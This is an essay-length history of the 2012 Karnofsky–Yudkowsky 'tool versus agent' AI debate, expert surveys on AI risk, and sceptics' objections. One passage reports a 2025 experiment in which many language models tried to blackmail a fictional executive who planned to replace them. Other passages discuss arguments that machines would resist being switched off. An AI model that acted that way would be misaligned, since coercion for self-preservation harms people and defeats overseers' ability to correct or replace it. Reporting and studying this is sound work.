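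Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, first addressed Karnofsky's sketch of a program that examines every possible action and reports the best. He pointed out that even Google Maps has to use shortcuts because there are too many routes to examine. Harder problems need cleverer shortcuts. Researchers took thirty years and invented new mathematics and programs to find a method that solves any position of a Rubik's Cube in at most twenty moves. A machine that makes better plans than people would have to do such research itself. The need for this research makes the machine's calculations harder to predict, but it does not show that the machine must also act on the results.

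They also disagreed about whether displaying an answer is harmless. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, Viliam Bur, in which a patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The program displays a message that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. In *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, a 2012 LessWrong discussion, one contributor replied that a tool would choose its answer separately from how it presented it. Bur's program selects its wording for the effect on the patient, so it is not a tool by this standard.

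That reply works as long as people can understand a plain display. The chess computer Deep Blue might recommend a pawn move, but its full reason would be a tree of billions of possible moves. A useful program must select what to show, and to select well it must predict what the reader will understand. It is then choosing its words for their effect, so Bur's example applies again. Karnofsky's distinction is therefore clearest for plans that people can check themselves, and it offers less protection with plans too complicated to check, which are the ones people would most want from a superintelligence.

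In the comments, Karnofsky tried to make his proposal more precise using AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI weighs every program that could be producing what it observes, which would take unlimited computing power, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Karnofsky suggested having a version of it print its plan in readable form and answer questions about the plan's effects. People would correct the program until its plans looked safe, then carry out the plans by other means.

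Yudkowsky replied that nobody could read such a plan, because AIXI's predictions combine an enormous number of programs that need not represent the world in terms a person would recognise. He added that asking the machine about the plan's effects would not help much either, since every action has countless effects and the machine would have to pick out the ones people care about. It might recommend a way to free up computer storage without mentioning that this would erase everyone's music. Karnofsky answered that he couldn't read the inner workings of Google Maps either, but that programmers had still given it a clear display, and he asked why general AI should be different. Yudkowsky thought most AI was already different, and told him to train a neural network and then ask it why it had classified something as it did.

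Even if people can build a safe tool, someone may turn it into an agent. In a 2011 discussion with Karnofsky, Tallinn pointed out that anyone could connect an oracle to a trivial "master" program that queries it for the next action and then carries that action out. His example was a program that repeatedly queries the oracle about which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that such an oracle would be enormously dangerous, but worried more that a person would use it to seize power. He also wrote that connecting Google Maps to one's car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

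By 2012 Karnofsky also answered that anyone reckless enough to release an untested agent to beat a rival was unlikely to apply MIRI's theory first, so the remedy was security against such people. This is a good argument against relying on Friendliness theory, but it gives no reason to think tools are more likely to stay tools. Muehlhauser observed that even if six teams built only tools, a seventh could build an agent and destroy the world.

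Yudkowsky also doubted that most software only gives advice. Computers reallocate memory without their owners' approval, and trading programs buy shares within microseconds. People notice the programs that need their approval and forget the rest. *Tools want to become agents*, a 2014 LessWrong post, points out that a tool is its owner's most capable resource, so the best plan it can find may be for the owner to use it as an agent. The essayist Gwern later argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would be more profitable and more intelligent, since they can choose which data to gather and how to use their computing power.

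Yudkowsky also had to explain why MIRI had not discussed tools before. He listed well-known researchers who had thought about AI without proposing tools, including John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of the field. A commenter named two others, Andrew Ng and Jeff Hawkins, who did think tools were the most likely approach. Yudkowsky's list is a fair defence against the charge of negligence, but it is not evidence that tools are unsafe.

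### The 2012 claims in 2026

Karnofsky had written that tool AI "ought to be our default picture" of general AI. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, posted in April 2023, a LessWrong contributor treated this as a forecast and asked whether it could now be graded. The forecast looked accurate at the time. The most impressive AI systems were language models, neural networks that learn to continue a text. Someone who asked one for a computer program received a program, which they could read, run or delete. The models also understood ordinary requests, although nobody had defined "what the user wants" in the formal terms that Yudkowsky had asked for.

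Companies then turned the same models into agents, using a method much like the one Tallinn had described. A simple program prompts the model for an action, carries it out, returns the result and prompts for the next one. Anthropic's Claude Code, released in 2025, writes and runs software this way. By default it needs the user's permission before changing a file or running a command. Users who find this tedious can turn it off with an option called "dangerously-skip-permissions". By October 2026 many people were running language models as agents for hours at a time, and driverless taxis were carrying passengers in several American cities.

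Karnofsky was right that the same AI can either advise or act, depending on a few lines of code around it, but wrong to expect most people to be content with advice. Yudkowsky and Gwern better predicted what people would want, and largely for the right reason, which is that having a person approve every step is slow and expensive. Karnofsky also expected a tool to show its reasoning clearly. But language models are neural networks, which Yudkowsky and Soares describe in their 2025 book as grown rather than crafted, because even their makers do not understand how they work.

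His doubts about Friendliness theory have held up better. Companies built the leading systems by testing a model, finding faults and training it again, not by writing down a goal and proving it safe. This is much closer to the trial and error that Karnofsky recommended. MIRI itself gave priority to policy from 2023. But he was 90% confident that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would prove unimportant, and that looks too high. Researchers now talk about "alignment" and seldom about Friendliness, but they still ask whether an AI's goals are compatible with human ones.

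Nobody has tested his other figure of 90%, because nobody has switched on a superintelligence with a supposedly Friendly goal. Yudkowsky found that estimate too gloomy, but later became at least as pessimistic about humanity's chances.

### What changed between 2012 and 2015

Karnofsky explained his change of mind in a 2016 Open Philanthropy memo, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. He thought the most important change in his views on AI was in how he interpreted the silence of experts.

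When Karnofsky first met MIRI's supporters, he felt unqualified to judge their ideas. He thought the most important fact about MIRI was that hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed it. He believed that the more important a subject was, the more likely it was to have a community of recognised experts. If the experts on AI did not support MIRI, he reasoned, they probably had strong counterarguments that they weren't bothering to publish. In 2011 he began to suspect that he had found one of these counterarguments. MIRI's supporters couldn't give him a good reason to expect AI to be an agent rather than a tool, while friends in technical jobs often found the idea of AI as a tool natural. The distinction between tools and agents was therefore both his own objection and a guess about what the experts were thinking.

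In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. They told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's questions or afraid of seeming unserious if they discussed them, and did not necessarily have a particular reason for dismissing the danger. In January 2014 GiveWell's staff began a brief investigation and spoke to several AI researchers. By June Karnofsky's best guess was that people were neglecting the problem even though work on it might help.

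Karnofsky skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before publication and thought its message very similar to MIRI's, though put more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it received a good deal of praise, and Stuart Russell agreed that giving machines the right goals was a real problem. Karnofsky read the critics and did not find them convincing. None of the AI researchers among them used his argument about tools, and his friends reported that many of Bostrom's points were new to their colleagues. Because of reports from the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015, he stopped believing that experts had strong counterarguments they had not published, though he thought the open letter was worded too broadly to count as an endorsement of Bostrom.

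Karnofsky decided that no academic field was responsible for the question. It combines technical and social problems, belongs to no particular branch of computer science, and has little to do with anyone's immediate work. Experts on machine learning have not necessarily thought about superintelligence, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

His view of the technology changed too. He learned about reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by rewards, and saw that this could make agents easier to build than tools. Deep learning also made it much harder to see how a program had reached its answer. He still thought tools had potential, but now saw a greater risk that they would prove impractical.

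He had also become more willing to trust abstract reasoning. In 2007 he thought that people rarely did much good unless they could try something, see how it went and adjust. Reading history made him less strict about this. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, used simple logic to reach conclusions that his contemporaries found repugnant, such as that the law should not punish homosexuality and that women should have equal rights. Karnofsky had expected this method to produce many absurd conclusions, but he found few. Bentham's record is weaker evidence than he thought, because readers remember Bentham partly for the conclusions that later generations came to share.

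MIRI's own improvements also had some influence. In a shorter post, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) said that he had gone from doubting the case for funding this work to advocating it, though he was not certain he had been right to change.

### What experts' silence can show

The silence that puzzled Karnofsky has at least three possible explanations. Experts might have examined the argument and agreed with it, but then some would probably have said so. They might have examined it and found it badly wrong, or they might not have examined it. Karnofsky favoured the second explanation in 2012 and the third by 2015.

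An example with invented numbers shows how the change could be reasonable. It leaves aside the possibility that the experts agree, and assumes that of 1,000 alarming arguments like MIRI's, experts have strong unpublished counterarguments to 800 and have never looked at the other 200. Any one argument then has an 80% chance of having a hidden counterargument. Experts usually don't bother to publish their counterarguments, so the example assumes they stay silent about 80% of the 800, or 640. It assumes they are silent about 90% of the arguments they haven't looked at, or 180. The outsider hears silence about 820 arguments, of which 640 have hidden counterarguments, so the silence lowers the probability from 80% to 78%.

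The silence has lowered the probability slightly, because experts who know what is wrong with an argument sometimes say so, while experts who have never looked at it have nothing to say. Almost all the outsider's confidence comes from the 80% he started with. In Karnofsky's case this was a general belief that ideas which so many people find silly usually are. That may be a good rule, but he had already applied it before he considered the silence, which gave it no further support.

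Conversations are much more informative. Suppose the outsider talks to experts and hears no strong counterargument. This should be rare if the experts have one, say 10% of cases, and common if they have never looked at the argument, say 80%, since they might think of a good objection on the spot in the other 20%. The outsider would hear no strong counterargument to 64 of the 640 arguments with hidden counterarguments, and to 144 of the 180 that nobody has examined. That leaves 208 arguments, of which 64 have hidden counterarguments, so the probability of a hidden counterargument falls from 78% to 31%.

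This 31% is not the probability that MIRI is wrong, because an argument can be bad even if no expert has looked at it. An outsider who learns that none has must still examine the argument himself or find someone who will. Karnofsky concluded roughly this, and decided to spend more time investigating strange ideas that might be important and to be quicker to suspect that experts had ignored them. He still thought it unwise to act on an argument just because it had no obvious flaw, and perfectly defensible for people with little time to go on supporting GiveWell's top charities.

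### How independent were his sources?

The obvious objection is that Karnofsky heard from an unrepresentative group. Much of his information about AI researchers came from friends who worked in the field. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute and by 2016 was his colleague at Open Philanthropy. People who already took the danger seriously organised the Puerto Rico conference. A researcher who thought the subject ridiculous was less likely to befriend Karnofsky or attend the conference, and one who did might have been too polite to argue.

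If so, it would not be so unusual to hear no counterargument even when good ones existed. Suppose this happens in 40% of such cases instead of 10%. Then 256 of the 640 arguments survive the conversations, compared with 144 of the other 180, and the probability of a hidden counterargument falls only from 78% to 64%. If his sources were so unrepresentative that he would have heard no counterargument in 80% of cases whether or not a good one existed, the conversations gave him no evidence about whether one did.

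More conversations help only if the people are independent. On the original figures, a second round with unconnected experts would reduce 31% to about 5%, but a second round with the first group's friends might leave it almost unchanged.

Karnofsky responded to this objection in his memo. He thought his changing social circle had played a fairly minor part. His other housemates were sympathetic to effective altruism but not closely involved in it, and he had little social contact with the rest of the community. He had also spent more time with conventionally successful people, and had not found their ideas more useful for his purposes. He did not think he had earlier rejected the argument to avoid associating with low-status people, though he knew of no good way to check. The same difficulty applies to his later views, because people can't easily tell how much their friends have influenced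 them.

Some of Karnofsky's friends had also had doubts. Dario Amodei, who joined the 2011 telephone call with Tallinn, said then that the ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they would probably not apply to what actually happened. Karnofsky already knew Amodei and Beckstead when he was a sceptic, since both read his 2012 critique before he posted it.

The reception of *Superintelligence* is better evidence than the conversations. Its critics included AI researchers who disliked the argument and had good reason to publish their best objections to it. Karnofsky did not choose these critics, although he judged their objections weak himself. He could have tested his conclusion further by asking randomly chosen AI researchers for their strongest objections to Bostrom's argument and having someone outside his circle judge the answers.

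## What did AI researchers object, and had they examined the argument?

By 2015 Karnofsky no longer believed that experts were keeping a strong counterargument to themselves. But many AI researchers had objected in public by then. Most argued either that a capable machine would not have dangerous goals, that intelligence does not work the way rationalists think, that the alarm is itself harmful, or that superintelligence is too far off to work on. Some of these critics had studied the argument for years, while others were mainly responding to the kind of scenario shown in *The Terminator*.

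### The panel at Asilomar

The sceptical panel that met at Asilomar in February 2009 had discussed the subject for several months by e-mail and telephone. AAAI, the AI researchers' association, lists 25 participants in its *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*. They included Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who became two of the best-known sceptics of the following years.

Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panel's members had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion. The members doubted that one would happen or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. They suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and sharing "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists in this realm". But Horvitz and Selman, who chaired the panel, did not give the rationale. They traced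 the worry to lay people, novelists, film-makers and futurists, and did not go through its premises. Some panellists also wanted research to define an intelligence explosion better and find out how likely one was. This was sensible, but without a proper definition it is hard to be confident that an intelligence explosion is unlikely.

A LessWrong reader looked for anything else the panel had published to justify its view and found nothing. A 2012 book reprint of *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* still carried a note that the final version had not appeared. The AI researcher Itamar Arel wrote in a reply printed with it that dismissing such scenarios might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Vernor Vinge was more relaxed in another reply, where he thought that more and more people would work on a good outcome, "mostly for happy reasons".

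The panel's researchers had considered the question for months and did not all agree. David McAllester, who chaired the panel's discussion of long-term control, expected machines to overtake people eventually and possibly within a couple of decades, according to Alexander (2015), in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. Most of the researchers felt comfortable, but an outsider could not find out why.

### Kruel's e-mails

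In 2011 a LessWrong member called Alexander Kruel began emailing researchers a list of questions. He explained that he was neither a journalist nor an academic and was writing for a "community blog", and he published the e-mail in *Interview series on risks from AI*. He asked when AI would be roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, and whether it might then make itself vastly superhuman within hours, days or five years. He also asked how likely human extinction was if someone built an AI that could modify itself and was "not provably non-dangerous".

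Kruel interviewed 37 people, most of whom found extinction implausible, according to *Kruel AI Interviews* by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Pat Hayes answered, "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Paul Cohen put the probability near zero and Peter Gacs put it near 1%. Michael Dyer was certain that people would lose their dominance, and thought they would survive only if "our robot masters decide to keep some of us around". Pei Wang thought it made little sense to speak of a probability.

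Kruel's respondents were mostly unafraid of human-level AI, although they generally expected it within about 25 years. Among the twenty who gave full answers about dates, the median estimate was a 10% chance by 2025 and an even chance by 2035. Quite a few of the group were trying to build general AI themselves, and such people tend to expect it sooner.

William Uther told Kruel that he expected trouble with AI to be more like the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water until the house floods, than like *The Terminator*. Rationalists had been making the same point with the example of an AI that makes paperclips. But Uther found such problems less worrying because the machine would not be trying to hurt anyone. Readers commenting on *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3* thought he had not considered how much harm a machine could do unintentionally. They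 also thought Kruel's e-mails should have made clear that people on LessWrong feared this kind of accident.

Other readers worried about the impression Kruel was making. One of them, commenting on *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2*, compared Peter Bentley's replies to those of a climate scientist dealing with a denier. Another complained that Kruel had sent busy people a series of absurd-sounding claims without the reasoning that connected them. This is a serious weakness in the interviews, because a one-line answer to an unexplained question records a first reaction. Hayes might have answered differently, or given reasons for the same answer, if he had read Omohundro first. Nils Nilsson at least looked at LessWrong before replying. He called its goals extremely important, but suspected that blogs like it were read mainly by people who already agreed.

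### "A capable machine would not have such goals"

Ben Goertzel knew the argument much better. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject. He was trying to build a general AI, and in 2008 MIRI helped to fund his project, OpenCog, and gave him the title of Director of Research. In 2010 MIRI's sympathisers told him on his blog that they hoped his work would fail so that he didn't kill everybody. One wrote that anyone who went ahead without being certain of safety was "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel replied with an essay, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010).

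Goertzel accepted that AI could wipe out humanity, but he rejected the stronger claim that anyone who builds an advanced general AI without something like a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race. He called this claim the Scary Idea. He complained that nobody had set out a clear argument for it, so he pieced one together himself.

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
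2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values would soon drift away from them.
3. Once AI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself enormously, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless the machine started with a provably Friendly design, it will then very probably not respect people's right to exist.

He found the first claim reasonably plausible, though he wondered whether broad intelligence might bring empathy with it. He doubted the others. Human values have changed throughout history and take many forms, and he took this as a sign that they are robust. He thought a sudden takeoff was possible but very unlikely before a machine had clearly matched a highly intelligent person, and he expected fairly gradual progress up to that point. He had no firm view on the fourth claim and believed that experiments would have to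 settle it. He also doubted that anyone could prove a machine safe, because nobody knew how to turn "safety" into a precise goal and because he expected any intelligent system running on a realistic amount of computing power to be partly unpredictable.

Goertzel therefore wanted to start by building simple general AIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and to develop a theory of AI ethics by studying their behaviour. People could then decide together whether to go on. McAllester also thought that early general AI would be safe and would make a good test bed. The plan assumes that no early machine takes off while people are studying it and that weak machines give reliable information about strong ones, and Yudkowsky rejected both assumptions.

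A LessWrong reader answered Goertzel with a calculation. He valued successful AI development at plus one, extinction at minus a million, and stopping to work on safety at zero. With even a one in ten thousand chance of extinction, continuing has an expected value of about minus 99. That result depends on his value for extinction, which he had made up, and on his value of zero for stopping. Goertzel thought stopping would be far worse than zero. People die every day of diseases that an advanced AI might cure, and he suggested that if avoiding AI counted as caution, the cautious were "killing my grandma". He also thought other technologies might kill everyone in the meantime.

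Muehlhauser took up the disagreement with Goertzel in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), which began with what they agreed on, including that involuntary death is bad and that humanity is on a risky course anyway. In a similar dialogue, Muehlhauser questioned Pei Wang, who was designing a system whose goals change as it learns. Wang expected such a machine's education to matter at least as much as its original design, so he didn't think anyone could guarantee its goals in advance. Goertzel and Wang had both thought about the premises, and both gave reasons based on how their own systems worked.

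Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Facebook, disputed the claim that most goals give a machine reasons to protect itself. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that evolution gave animals the drive to survive and dominate, and that a machine would have no such drive unless someone built it in. Stuart Russell replied online that a machine needs no such drive, since a robot sent to fetch coffee has the same reason to stay switched on as Omohundro's chess player. LeCun answered that only an incompetent engineer would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards, and that people would add more safeguards as problems appeared. LeCun did examine the argument, and his exchange with Russell led to the same question as Goertzel's essay, whether engineers will get the chance to correct their mistakes.

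Later experiments have given some evidence on LeCun's first point. In 2025 Anthropic gave sixteen language models access to a fictional company's e-mail, which showed that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Many of the models tried to blackmail him. Nobody had deliberately built in a drive to survive, which counts against LeCun. But the situation was contrived, and the models had learned from text written by people, so they may have been imitating what a person would do rather than following Omohundro's reasoning.

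### "Intelligence does not work that way"

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, wrote in 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. In a fuller 2017 essay, he argued that people saw machines do one thing well and wrongly credited them with the general ability a person would need to do it. For example, when a man says that a photograph shows people playing frisbee in a park, we assume that he also knows roughly what shape a frisbee is and whether people can eat one. A program of that time could label the photograph just as well without any of this knowledge. Brooks also expected the world to have long experience of less capable machines before a superintelligence arrived, much as Hanson did.

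Brooks was right about the programs of 2017, but by 2026 an ordinary chatbot could both label the photograph and answer the questions about frisbees, so the limit he described did not last. He also missed the argument by using the word "malevolent". Dafoe and Russell (2016) pointed out in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the danger need not come from malice.

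LeCun makes the related objection that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He considers human intelligence highly specialised, and he has argued for years that language models will not reach human level because they do not understand the physical world. This is a reason to expect superintelligence later, or from a different kind of system, but not a reason to think that such a system would be safe.

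Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, came closer to addressing the argument's premises. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Ernie Davis*, he discussed his disagreements with Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Russell about how much power greater intelligence brings, and how hard it is to design a machine that people can turn off or to give one safe ethical principles. The disagreement about power matters because the rationalists' argument needs a machine that can get its way as well as think. A genius in a locked cell may be unable to get out. Bostrom would reply that the genius could persuade the guard to help, but neither he nor Davis could test this on a superintelligence.

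### "The alarm itself does harm"

The Asilomar panel wanted to turn public attention back to "actionable, shorter-term challenges", including privacy, legal liability for automated decisions, and malicious software that could learn. Etzioni complained that gloomy predictions often ignored the medical errors and car accidents that AI might prevent. Dafoe and Russell compared his complaint to telling engineers not to study meltdowns because nuclear power might one day be cheap.

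Their reply is sound but incomplete, because the objection is about the effects of spreading the argument, which could be harmful even if every premise were true. Sceptics often warned against bans on AI research, though in 2015 the leaders of the worried side did not want bans either. MIRI now does want a halt, so researchers who feared that the alarm would lead to demands to stop their work were right about some of the people raising it.

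The complaint about distraction is easier to test. In experiments published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed more than 10,000 people in Britain and America different news headlines about AI. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is reassuring about public opinion, but the experiments did not cover research money or legislators' time, which are more limited.

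### Surveys and headlines

Researchers had disagreed about the danger long before LessWrong existed. In the early 1970s Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. When asked about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half of those who answered called it negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

Müller and Bostrom (2016) mention this poll in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* and report a larger one that they ran in 2012 and 2013. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person, and asked by what year it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. They then asked respondents to assume that it would exist at some point and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely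 good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". They sent the questions to people who had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI, people at two conferences on general AI, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most-cited living authors in the field.

| | Answered | Even chance by (median) | Bad or extremely bad (mean) | Extremely bad alone (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 35% | 18% |
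| General AI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 36% | 24% |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 19% | 6% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 21% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 31% | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom wrote in their summary that experts saw about one chance in three of a bad outcome. This is accurate for the whole sample, but 72 of the 170 answers came from people from two general AI conferences, who were the most worried. Müller and Bostrom had organised one of those conferences, on the impacts and risks of general AI, and hosted the other. The table with the one-in-three figure also shows that the most-cited authors thought a good outcome about three times as likely as a bad one.

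The low response rates are another problem, because people who find the subject silly are less likely to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, refused to take part in "such a biased questionnaire" and let the authors quote him. The authors wrote again to 28 people who had not replied and got three answers. Those three did not expect AI later than the other respondents did, but they are too few to show whether non-response skewed the results.

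Newspapers had been quoting Ng and LeCun as proof that real AI researchers weren't worried about superintelligence, so in May 2015 Alexander published a list of researchers who were. He named ten living ones, including Russell, McAllester, Shane Legg of DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. The list disproved the claim that no serious researcher took superintelligence seriously, but it included people who expected it without wanting to prevent it. Hans Moravec welcomed robots as humanity's heirs, and Andrew Davison, who works on robot vision, said only that everyone should be talking about the subject and that he was not very optimistic.

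Etzioni then ran his own poll, described in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. In March 2016 AAAI sent 193 of its fellows, researchers honoured for long service to the field, Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and a single question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty (41%) replied. None chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni reported the results under the headline that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

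Etzioni had not asked the fellows whether superintelligence was a threat. Russell, one of them, had answered "more than 25 years" and was astonished to be counted as unconcerned. He and Dafoe pointed out that Etzioni could equally have announced that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. They also showed that Etzioni's results agreed with Müller and Bostrom's, since most people in the earlier survey had put even human-level AI more than 25 years away. Etzioni had treated anything beyond 25 years as too distant to foresee, and they wrote that by that standard people could also ignore climate change.

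Dafoe and Russell were right about the poll, though their own evidence was thin. They reported that more than half of the most-cited authors gave a bad outcome at least a 15% chance, but only 29 of those authors had answered. In his response that November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He did not defend his inference from the dates, and wrote that "time will tell". He was already familiar with the subject, having co-written a paper in 1994 that urged researchers to build software that avoids harming people.

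Grace and her colleagues ran a better survey in 2016, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, and 352 answered, about 22%. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The survey also included a version of Russell's argument that a highly capable machine might pursue the wrong goals. Of those who answered, 70% thought the argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but only 5% placed the problem among the most important in the field, and 63% thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems.

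So most researchers accepted the problem, and most would rather work on something else. These answers were consistent, because a problem can be important and still be hard to make progress on. *Why Don't AI Researchers Panic?* (2017), a blog post about the survey, suggests that many of them expected the risk to be easier to deal with later, when they understood the machines better. It also offers a less flattering calculation, in which a researcher sees a 5% risk of extinction, thinks he has a 0.01% chance of preventing it, and fears a 50% chance of losing his job if he tries. He would have to value humanity 100,000 times as much as his job for the attempt to be worthwhile.

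### "It is too far off to work on"

Ng gave the most famous version of this objection in 2015, when he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. People may one day settle and even overcrowd Mars, he argued, but nobody has landed there yet, so we can't do anything useful about it now. Ng had sat on the Asilomar panel, so he can't have been new to the subject. But his comparison is about timing and doesn't rebut the claims about what a superintelligence would want.

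Two members of the worried side replied in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) that they expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did. They wanted to start early because they thought making it safe would take several decades of research and coordination. On this view, the arrival date matters only relative to how long the safety work will take. If safety needs thirty years and superintelligence is certainly a century away, the work can wait. The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2024 and an even chance by 2050, so anyone who believed those dates and thought safety needed thirty years should have started already.

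Expert forecasts have changed a great deal, and not always in the same direction. At a conference in 2006, 100 of 123 participants said that machines would take more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it. In 2016 Grace's survey respondents gave machines an even chance of doing "every task" better and more cheaply than people by the early 2060s. She asked other respondents about every occupation instead, which should mean much the same, and their date for an even chance was the late 2130s. That a change of wording moved the date by more than seventy years suggests that most of them had no settled opinion.

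Later surveys have produced earlier dates. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gave an even chance by around 2059. A year later 2,778 researchers answered the same question, and their combined estimate was 2047. In both surveys the median estimate for the chance of an extremely bad outcome was still 5%. About 15% of those invited in 2023 took part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace defended her methods as better than usual for such surveys, and pointed out that a larger survey had a response rate of only 4%.

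Forecasters still disagreed widely in 2026. In July, users of the forecasting site Metaculus estimated that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reported a median of 2050 from its expert panel. The institute had asked the panel to assume that general AI arrives before 2100, and had set a demanding standard, an AI better than nearly all professionals in every job that is not mainly physical. Even 2050 is well within the lifetime of most people who read Ng's remark. The dates by which Kruel's respondents and the most-cited authors saw a 10% chance of a human-level machine have passed without one, an outcome to which their forecasts gave a 90% chance.

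Some of the obstacles sceptics pointed to disappeared sooner than the dates suggest. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides for the Future of Life Institute, Selman listed understanding ordinary language as a major unknown. He used an example from Etzioni in which a large ball crashes through a table because it was made of Styrofoam, and the machine has to say whether "it" means the ball or the table. Language models now answer such questions easily. Selman, who had co-chaired the Asilomar panel, said in 2023 that his estimate of how far AI had come had risen at least sixfold within a few months, because ChatGPT grasped meaning and earlier programs had not.

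Ng's argument that nobody could do useful work yet has held up better than his claim that superintelligence was far off, since most current safety research involves experiments on a working model. Some early work did prove useful, though. For example, the account of why a machine might resist being switched off gave later researchers something to test for.

### How much of the argument did researchers know?

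In May 2023 many of the most prominent people in AI signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Researchers still disagreed widely about the risk. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, while LeCun puts it at effectively zero.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find out whether familiarity with the argument explained such differences. He found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the fourth premise of the rationalists' argument. The least worried experts tended to know least about such ideas. Respondents fell roughly into two groups, those who saw AI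 as a tool that people control and those who saw it as an agent that people might not control. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky had argued over the same distinction in 2012.

This is the most direct evidence that many experts had not examined the argument, but it does not show that reading the argument would change their minds. People who find a subject alarming read more about it, and those who dismissed it early had no reason to learn its vocabulary. Goertzel and LeCun both knew the argument well and rejected it. A researcher can also understand why a machine might resist being switched off without knowing the idea's technical name.

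## Can an argument be judged by the people who hold it?

Goertzel and LeCun could test the argument about superintelligence against their own work on AI. Most people can't, but they can look at who believes it. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer who runs the bookmarking site Pinboard, recommended doing so in a talk at a conference in Zagreb in October 2016. The talk had the same title as Bostrom's book, *Superintelligence*, and the subtitle "The Idea That Eats Smart People". He told the audience that he wanted to vaccinate them against the idea.

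### The visitors in robes

Cegłowski asked his listeners to imagine people in robes and beads coming to the door to announce that a UFO will visit Earth in two years. The householder questions them for an hour and is completely persuaded. If he considers only their reasons, which Cegłowski called the inside view, he should join them. But he also knows that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and judging by all his experience, they are a cult. Cegłowski called this the outside view, and thought it a good reason to resist an argument even if one cannot refute it.

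He thought clever people especially needed this protection. Believers in superintelligence were often "freakishly smart" and could out-argue almost anyone, and he wondered whether very clever minds were both easier to convert and better at converting others. He considered himself easy to persuade too. AI scenarios gave him the same feeling as a radio show about conspiracies that he used to listen to in his twenties while driving home through the forests of Vermont. Sometimes he pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him.

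Cegłowski also called the belief a religion, one that could give atheists the comforts of faith by letting them imagine building God instead of worshipping him. In his description, the machine is all-knowing and all-powerful, and is either benevolent or the Devil. Believers must act at once, and they need money. He counted four ways a superintelligence might make people immortal: developing new medicine, scanning their brains, rebuilding them from other people's memories, or restoring them from a backup if we already live in a simulation.

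The likeness between superintelligence and God is no evidence that superintelligence is impossible, because a machine far cleverer than people would have some of God's powers whether or not anyone found that comforting. But it does make the number and intelligence of the believers weaker evidence that they are right. If an idea would spread among clever programmers even if it were false, its popularity with them is little evidence that it is true.

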